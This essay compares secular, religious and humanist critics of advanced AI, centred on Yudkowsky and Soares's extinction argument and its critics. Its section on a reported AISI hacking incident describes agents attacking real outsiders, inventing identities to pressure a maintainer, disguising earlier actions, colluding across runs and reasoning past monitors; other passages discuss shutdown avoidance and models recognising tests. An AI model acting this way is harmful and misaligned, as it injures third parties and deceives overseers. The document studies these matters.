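# Techno-pessimism across worldviews: how secular, religious and anti-technology critics describe the dangers of advanced AI

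## What techno-pessimism is and what the critics disagree about

Techno-pessimism is the view that a technology, or technological development in general, is likely to do more harm than good unless people stop it or fundamentally change it. People who hold some version of this view about artificial intelligence (AI) include atheists, bishops, Marxists, conservatives, computer researchers and people who would rather live without computers, though some of them reject the label. They agree that advanced AI is dangerous, but disagree about what the danger is, what people stand to lose and what to do about it.

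The critics' disagreements can be fundamental. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that humanity would by default lose control of any superhuman AI it built, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They expect the machine to have "strange and alien preferences", as quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

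Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and Orthodox Christian, looks instead for a spiritual source of the danger. In a 2023 essay for The Free Press, he asks "what force lies behind the screens and wires" of the internet, and warns readers to expect a supernatural answer. RealClearReligion's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* (2024) quotes his argument that anyone who takes Christianity seriously, and believes in a demonic realm that tries to draw people away from God, should expect demons to work through technology. His reason is that nothing else gets human attention so well.

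Yudkowsky and Soares locate the fault in the machine's goals, so on their view a reliable way of giving machines good goals would remove it. This conflicts with Kingsnorth's position, because in his view a machine that did exactly what its makers wanted could still serve the power he fears.

### Three strengths of techno-pessimism

General definitions of techno-pessimism do not capture this variety. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, describes it as a bleak disposition to assume that technological advances will make human life worse. *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, describes pessimists as making the milder claim that the overall value of technological progress is questionable. Both descriptions concern technology in general, but someone can fear one technology while welcoming nearly all others.

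A pessimist does not have to think that the bad outcome is more likely than the good one. Few people would call someone an optimist for believing that a technology has an 80% chance of making life better and a 20% chance of ending it. Even when the bad outcome is unlikely, the expected harm exceeds the expected good if the loss is large enough. At a 20% chance, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. Some critics would refuse to make this comparison, because they do not think that the loss they have in mind belongs on the same scale as the gain.

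The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Techno-Optimism* that optimism about technology comes in weak and strong forms. Pessimism does too, and it is useful to grade it by how much would have to change before the pessimist's objection no longer applied.

The weakest techno-pessimist claim is that a technology is dangerous as companies now build it, but that better methods, more time or different owners might make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view in principle, though their forecast is dark. In the passages that Hanson quotes, they allow that a mechanical mind could feel joy if people carefully crafted it to have that ability.

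A stronger claim is that a technology is dangerous in any form, so no improvement would answer the objection. Genetic engineering is an example from outside AI. In *Theology and Technology*, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld reports two worries about altering the DNA that parents pass on to their children. One is that the changes may have unforeseen effects on later generations, which better science might eventually correct. The other comes from the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to the "drive to mastery" behind the project and thinks it destroys people's appreciation of their powers as a gift. Making the procedure perfectly safe would not answer Sandel's objection, and might make matters worse by making it popular.

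The strongest form of techno-pessimism holds that technological society itself is the danger and that AI is only its latest product. Kingsnorth holds this view as well as his view about spirits. He calls techno-industrial culture "the Machine" and traces it from the First Industrial Revolution to AI. The position makes more sense if "technology" is understood broadly. Herzfeld counts the skills, habits and social structures around a tool as part of the technology. In this sense, a car includes roads, fuel supply, driving skills and traffic rules, and someone who refuses to own a car still has to live with the rest.

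How pessimistic critics are is a poor guide to how drastic a remedy they want. Someone who rejects all of industrial society may ask readers only to put down their phones. Yudkowsky and Soares object to AI on comparatively narrow grounds, but Penguin, their British publisher, presents their book as a call to stop developing superintelligence immediately.

### What AI systems are and what they can do

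Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, which take in text and produce text in response. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and let it work through a task over many steps. Engineers call the result an AI agent.

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, which other programmers can read to find out what the software will do. To make a language model, engineers write a learning procedure and apply it to an enormous amount of text. The model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the procedure measures how far the prediction was from the real word, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error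 smaller. After trillions of predictions, the model can write an essay or a computer program, although no engineer has written the rules by which it does so. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted".

Developers then train the model further, in part by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This works especially well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

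Developers therefore cannot look up a model's aims as they would a line of code. They have to infer them, mostly from how the model behaves and partly from studying its weights, and this matters to almost every critic. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers, or people generally, want. Whose wishes the system should follow is a political question, since a system that obeys its owner perfectly may still harm everybody else.

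Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The two ideas often appear together, but a person could expect superintelligence and think it harmless, or think that much weaker systems could do irreversible damage in the wrong hands.

Much of the dispute over how close current systems come to superintelligence concerns one measurement, the "time horizon" of an AI agent. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The time horizon is the task length, measured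 in human working time, at which that chance falls to one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the number describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do.

By this measure AI is improving very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are weaker at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot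 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

Some observers think these figures overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times what Google observes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involve running trained models.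 Both sets of numbers can be right. METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, since they have clear instructions and require no knowledge of the workplace.

The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true value of a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

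Critics rely on these measurements to different degrees. Critics who predict superintelligence within a few years assume that the trend will continue and will spread from tasks whose results can be checked to the rest of intellectual work. The objection to a machine comforting the lonely or hearing confessions does not depend on a forecast.

### Four questions for every critic

Critics of AI are hard to compare because each describes the danger in the vocabulary of a particular tradition. They are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: where does the danger come from, what do people stand to lose, could things have gone otherwise, and what should people do now?

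Where critics think the danger comes from usually shapes the remedy they propose. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative American journal, sorts recent books on technology by whether they treat the problem as economic, political or cultural, and notes that each diagnosis implies a different idea of a repaired society. Writers who blame the largest Silicon Valley companies want checks on the rich and powerful, while those who think machines have emptied the culture of meaning want new values, which regulators cannot provide. The essay is openly partisan, which is a reason for some caution about its summaries of its opponents, but the link between diagnosis and remedy holds well beyond the books it reviews.

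Critics who might otherwise sound alike differ on what people stand to lose. Extinction is the most obvious loss, but people could also lose their livelihood, their ability to think for themselves, their relationship with God or control of their government, even if everyone remained alive and comfortable.

Whether things could have gone otherwise depends partly on who or what is to blame. If particular executives made reckless choices, other executives or a law could have produced a different result, but if competition or the nature of technology drives the process, replacing the executives would change little. A position in between is that people may have a real choice about a technology early on and lose it once everyone around them depends on it. Herzfeld recalls that Henry David Thoreau, the author of *Walden* (1854), could decline to ride the railway but could not bring back the landscape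 as it was before the tracks.

Evidence can settle parts of these questions, such as how fast AI is improving or whether a safety method works, but not all of them, because critics also draw on a worldview to decide what counts as a person, a harm or a rescue. The argument over embryonic stem cells is an example. For those who believe that a human being is a person from conception, research that destroys embryos kills people, and in 2001 Pope John Paul II compared it to infanticide. Others saw a promising source of treatments. No laboratory result could have settled who was right. Herzfeld recounts that the quarrel eased when scientists learned to make similar cells from a patient's own adult tissue. Opponents had objected to destroying embryos, not to the treatments themselves, so the new method met their objection while giving researchers much of what they wanted.

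AI raises the question of what makes someone a person. Christians and Jews hold that God made humans in his own image, and Herzfeld distinguishes three ways in which theologians have understood this. Some place the image in a human capacity, usually reason, some in the task of ruling or caring for the earth, and some in relationships with God and other people. A believer who takes the first view has cause to be troubled by a machine that reasons better than any human. On the last view, the machine's reasoning takes nothing away from anyone, and the concern is whether people let machines replace one another's company.

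A proposal meant to help people can look harmful to someone with a different worldview. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, hopes that as AI takes over analytical work, governments will help make caring for others a respected and decently paid career. Lee thinks this would protect human dignity from automation. The Claremont essay argues that it would domesticate the species and reduce humans to "one another's pets", and that people can know what machines cannot replace only if they recover a belief in the soul.

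Readers cannot predict a critic's conclusions from the critic's religion or lack of one. The historian Lynn White blamed the command in Genesis to "subdue" the earth for much of the modern ecological crisis. The theologian Philip Hefner, starting from the same doctrine of the image of God, calls humans "created co-creators" and sees a new vaccine as a way to take part in God's work of healing.

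## The secular extinction argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, without using a religious premise, that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. They do not expect existing chatbots to kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, notes that they also spend little time predicting dates.

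### Five steps from physical minds to extinction

The argument begins with materialism, the view that minds are physical processes. If a human brain thinks with ordinary matter, no law of physics confines thinking to brains or limits it to the human level. This is close to a deduction, but it establishes only that superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give empirical reasons for expecting somebody to build it. Some companies openly plan to, the profits could be very large, and AI systems may take over AI research and speed it up. A reader who believes that thought requires an immaterial soul can reject materialism, but would still face machines that plan and invent better than people do, whether or not the machines really think.

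Yudkowsky and Soares next claim that training produces systems nobody designed in detail. This empirical claim is the least disputed part of the book. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot tell from its DNA how the child will behave.

In the third step of their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect training to produce AI systems that want things, because training rewards success and systems that persistently steer towards an outcome succeed more often. They use "want" to describe how a system behaves, whatever it may or may not feel. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win, for example, because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins.

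Such a system may pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Suppose engineers train a program on a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same score on every training level, so the score cannot distinguish between them. If the program has learned to go right rather than get the coin, the difference appears only when someone moves the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Logic shows that a finite set of training situations can fit more than one goal, but it does not show that the goal a system ends up with will be deadly.

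For this point, the book relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution. When food was scarce, a taste for sugar and fat helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, so natural selection favoured it. Their descendants now have supermarkets and crave ice cream and Doritos, which do not help them reproduce. By the same reasoning, a system that developers train to be helpful and honest might acquire desires that only coincided with helpfulness during training, and pursue them in strange ways once it has new options.

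Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be extraordinarily hard for developers to find and correct such goals in time, and compare the work to three kinds of engineering. A space probe may reveal its defects only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than the reactor's operators can respond. In computer security, an intelligent opponent searches for the one case the defenders overlooked, and with a superintelligence that opponent could be the system itself.

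The fourth step is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the agent turns the solar system into computing material to improve its chances. The goal is harmless, but the agent's demand for computing power has no limit.

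The argument about shutdown is simple. Let *p* be the probability that a machine's goal is achieved if the machine keeps running, and *q* the probability if someone switches it off. Whenever *p* is greater than *q*, a machine with no other goal does better by preventing the switch-off, whatever the goal is. This deduction is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the machine has no other goal. A machine that gave enough weight to obeying its operators would let them switch it off, and the deduction does not show which kind of machine training will produce.

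Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence as surely as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army. The switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person and copy itself in minutes. These are facts about hardware, but the claim that faster thought would guarantee victory rests on analogy and on a three-chapter story in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

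If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power). Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure would require each step to be about 99.9% certain. But the case for stopping does not require a probability near 99.5%, because the loss would be so large.

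### Why the argument is secular

No step in this chain requires malice from the machine or its makers. In the Sable story, the machine covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels because it has uses for the energy, and people are in the way. If the fault lies in the method, honest engineers at a well-run company would produce the same disaster, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for better people to run the laboratories.

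Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the loss in secular terms. For a materialist, death is final, whereas a Christian may believe that the dead have not lost everything. Extinction would kill the 8.3 billion people now alive and prevent every life that might have followed. Some critics, including secular humanists, nevertheless regard the argument as religion in disguise.

### Objections and replies

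The third step depends mostly on the comparison with evolution, which Kraus finds weak. AI developers oversee training, pause it to check progress, set clever tests and make changes, while no engineer did any of this for evolution. Developers also have to sell useful products and obey the law. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some comparisons make alignment look easier than the book suggests. They respond that superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves or outthink their owners. Kraus points out that this is another analogy. Evolution is a real case of selection producing minds with desires of their own, but one example cannot establish how far an AI's desires will depart from what it was trained for when engineers are checking for that difference.

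A gap might also be harmless. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the resource list for a video about the book, includes a critique in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. An AI with very odd motivations would threaten nobody if it also reliably refused to seize power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though, developers would have to instil that refusal through the same kind of training, and it would have to hold in situations the training never covered.

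For Kraus, perhaps the best reason for optimism is that current AI systems might find ways to align the next generation, which could then do the same for its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help researchers see what is going on inside a model, but reply that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They argue that an AI able to discover a real solution by itself would already be too capable to trust, and that people could not tell a right solution from a wrong one.

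The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 tests that last reply. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day using several checking programs, but will need months to understand how it works. People can therefore rely on an AI's solution before they understand it. They could do so here because mathematicians had stated exactly what needed proving. Nobody has stated "this system will not harm us" as precisely, so Yudkowsky and Soares's reply still holds, though in a weaker form than they gave it.

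Other critics doubt that intelligence brings so much power. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit. If a superintelligence is by definition better than everyone at strategy, plotting and invention, its victory follows fairly easily, and the real dispute is over whether anyone can build one. Kraus makes the more practical point that Sable succeeds because its makers do no real safety testing and its victims never suspect an AI. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would hinder it. Cheap AI models could read everything a stronger one writes and report signs of plotting, and billions of other AI agents might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the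 agents could cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

The deepest disagreement is over whether we can learn anything from weaker systems about the first one strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can learn little, because a system that people can safely test is not in a position to defeat humanity. They liken relying on earlier methods to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus answers that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between weaker and stronger systems. If capabilities rise gradually, developers will see many small failures they can learn from.

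This disagreement also affects what could count as evidence. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The complaint has force if bad behaviour in weak systems always counts for the theory but good behaviour never counts against it. Still, several steps in the book's argument have consequences that people can check before a superintelligence exists. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, capable agents should sometimes pursue a goal through harmful actions that nobody asked for, and training should often fail to prevent this.

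### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, saw such behaviour in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

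Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people use, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a public project, invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

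Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but false identities were useful for reaching its goal, so the incident is a small real example of the fourth step in the book's argument. The incident also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that AI agents might work together. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

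Details of the test weaken the comparison with Sable. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. No agent tried to break out of the sealed environment or attack AISI's own systems, as a machine trying to escape might have done.

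Mythos 5's reasoning described the people it was attacking as simulated, which raises the question of whether it "knew" that its target was real. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

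When asked directly about the same situation, the model usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently carried out attacks that they identified, when asked, as causing real harm. This is strong evidence for one part of the book's case, that a model can accurately describe what people want and still act against it. Teaching a model the right answers therefore does not ensure that it acts rightly.

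Järviniemi and colleagues believe that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, the model often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every plainly invalid inference they identified favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. This is a problem for Kraus's proposal that AI monitors read what stronger systems write. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

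But the researchers think the bias came from a drive to finish the assigned task rather than from a hidden purpose, though they caution that their evidence is indirect. If they are right, the incident fits the book's account of how goals lead to harmful means better than its prediction of "strange alien purposes". The operators had chosen the goal, but the limit on how to pursue it failed. That kind of fault might be easier to fix than an alien desire, though a very capable system with the same fault could still do enormous damage.

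The signs of improvement are hard to interpret. The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking scenarios and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
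| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, as we would expect from Kraus's picture of gradual learning. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or better at recognising a test. A low score can also mislead because of the reasons models give for holding back. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the main stated reason was that the attack would run into practical obstacles, which matter less as models become more capable.

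### METR's review and the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing.

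METR's reason for its rating matters more to Yudkowsky and Soares than the rating itself. Safety that depends on limited capability lasts only as long as the limits do, and METR's own measurements show capabilities growing quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that capabilities and behaviour will change suddenly as models grow. The book's argument depends on this kind of change, which Anthropic does not predict but could not rule out.

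A sudden change could come from AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed. In the book's story, Sable can solve the hypothesis when it finishes training, before it takes over the world. According to Williams, Yudkowsky called the proof the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" that people had named in advance. Few had expected it so soon. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a group of famous mathematical questions, and forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of the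 year.

Williams also gives the opposite interpretation, that the skill behind such a proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The proof removes one reason for complacency, the belief that results of this depth were decades away. It provides much less evidence about whether a system that can prove theorems would want to take over the world or be able to.

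### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race by treaty. Kraus reports that under their proposal, states would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI, their institute, credits its Technical Governance Team with helping to draft the text. The halt has to be international because their thesis applies to any group anywhere, so a ban in one country would leave groups elsewhere able to cause the same disaster. Chips are the natural point of control because training a leading model takes large numbers of them in data centres that inspectors can find. The scheme would be harder to enforce if better methods let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips.

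Enforcement is the hardest part of such a treaty. By the book's logic, the treaty would fail if one capable country ignored it, so its members would need a way to stop countries that never signed. Yudkowsky and Soares assign this task to governments, not to private individuals such as those who cited extinction when they turned to violence in April 2026.

People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears disagree about whether to call for such drastic measures. The blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the book describes a split between MIRI and "incrementalists", who think a moderate message preserves their access to government, universities and industry. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. Kraus would like to see less drastic measures too, which could be valuable if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Yudkowsky and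 Soares do not expect a series of alarming events to build support for these measures, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks.

By the end of 2026, governments had begun to regulate AI and hold talks about it, but had not agreed to halt any of its development. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans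 involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even if they did agree to this, it would not stop companies from training a superintelligence.

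## Secular humanists who distrust both the industry and the extinction argument

Some of the harshest critics of Yudkowsky and Soares are fellow atheists. Several are secular humanists, who hold that people can live good and meaningful lives without religion. These critics think AI is already hurting people and giving a few companies too much power. They also suspect that many people in the technology industry believe in superintelligence much as others believe in God.

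### Epstein on technology as a religion

Greg Epstein is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, where he serves students and staff who have no religion. In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), he argues that technology has become the world's most powerful religion and needs a reformation. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse*, that he means this both literally and as a long metaphor.

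Epstein uses "religion" to mean a grand story that supports particular beliefs and practices. In Silicon Valley's story, technology will bring abundance and perhaps end death. The story also has a hell, in which runaway AI destroys humanity. Epstein counts the steeply rising "hockey stick" graph of profits and users among the religion's symbols, and bowing over a phone as its daily ritual.

A few people literally worship AI. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein recounts how Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI. Epstein's other main example is Roko's Basilisk, which a user called Roko posted on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that would torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it. Yudkowsky eventually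 banned discussion of the idea, saying it had harmed some readers. The episode shows that some people on the forum took the idea seriously, but the ban is poor evidence that the forum adopted it as doctrine.

Epstein traces these beliefs to the fear of death. Because life is short and uncertain, he argues, people imagine powers that could rescue them and follow whoever claims to speak for those powers. He applies this to warnings as well as promises. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at 10%. Epstein compares such figures to preaching about hell, because people who believe them have a strong motive to follow whoever offers a way out.

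Epstein calls himself an atheist about traditional religion but an agnostic about technology's prophecies. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), he grants that technology, unlike some religions, has a "non-zero chance" of causing an apocalypse. But he objects that focusing on the distant future takes attention away from present harm, such as data centres that use scarce water near Mexico City while farmers run short. Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher, showed him Detroit, where thousands of cameras monitor residents, and told him that the tech apocalypse had already arrived but was "unevenly distributed".

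Epstein thinks people can correct these harms because people caused them. He wants governments to regulate technology companies and break up the largest, and in most cases he wants slower development. He does not want to abolish the technology, just as he does not want to abolish Christianity.

His interviewers at the Center for Humane Technology, Daniel Barcay and Aza Raskin, agreed with much of this but thought he underrated what AI can do. Barcay pointed out that a grand claim can still be correct. If the grand claims about AI are correct, religious language is dangerous for a different reason, because people waiting for a god may forget to ask who is designing it. Epstein replied that there was too little evidence that AI would transform everything. That position was easier to defend in 2024, before independent mathematicians confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude's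 help.

### Becker and Grba on the promise of salvation

Adam Becker, a physicist and science writer, attacks the same promises in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls them the "ideology of technological salvation" and sums them up as "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". Peters (2025), in *Technological Salvation?*, quotes his main objection, that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war come from politics, not a lack of technology. Even with a perfectly aligned machine, people would still have to persuade one another and agree on what is fair.

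This is a good argument against expecting AI to save the world, but it does little to show that AI could not destroy it. A machine could kill people without being able to end war or inequality. To dismiss the extinction argument, Becker also has to show that superintelligence is unlikely.

David Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, lists the reasons Becker gives: engineers would first have to understand and copy the human brain, exponential trends in computing always slow down, and intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Wood campaigns for AI safety and is a hostile reader, but his replies are strong. He points out that developers now produce AI systems through training, without copying a brain. He argues that progress does not have to follow a smooth curve if it continues until AI can improve AI, and that humans came to dominate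 chimpanzees even though no single number captures everything humans do better. Events have supported Wood on the first two points, since nobody copied a brain to build the systems that METR tests, and those systems are improving very quickly.

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, goes further than Becker and calls speculation about advanced AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He argues that nobody can forecast superintelligence reliably, because researchers have no precise definition of intelligence and no earlier case to compare it with. This is an equally good reason to distrust a 99.5% chance of doom and certainty that the chance is close to zero. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue only that the machine would seek power as a means to some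 other goal.

Grba is more persuasive about who benefits. Leading companies warn that AI could be catastrophic, then suggest that only firms with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should be licensed to build it. The suspicion that such warnings are self-serving fits the companies better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to shut the research down. Karpf recalls in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* that Becker nevertheless titled his Atlantic review of their book "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

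Some history supports the idea that doomsayers can help the industry without meaning to. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Farrell (2025) writes that people who thought superintelligence was near and wanted it to be safe founded OpenAI and persuaded rich backers to fund it. Some of them later left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risks more seriously. Fear of the technology thus helped start the race to build it. Farrell adds that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips mainly because officials expected AI that could soon improve itself. Whether or not these officials were right, a small community's forecast had shaped national policy with little public debate.

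The critics' claim that fear of extinction diverts resources from present problems is harder to support. Grba reports that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave about $413 million for research on AI risks between 2012 and 2024. Epstein writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion for data centres. The lower figure is about 12,000 times those grants. Altman was describing an ambition rather than spending, but far more money clearly goes to building AI than to warning about it.

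### Geraci, Thelot and the apocalyptic pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made an early and influential comparison between AI and religion in 2008, when he likened popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, people who feel trapped in a flawed world expect a perfect one to replace it, and expect to enter it in new, better bodies. Geraci was writing mainly about AI's promised benefits.

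Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to AI's dangers and finds the same six stages in religious and technological versions:

| Stage | Religious story | AI story |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed present | The world is sinful and full of suffering | Human bodies and minds are weak |
| Prophecy | A prophet foretells the end | Experts foretell superintelligence |
| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
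| Crisis | Good and evil meet in a final conflict | A misaligned machine threatens humanity |
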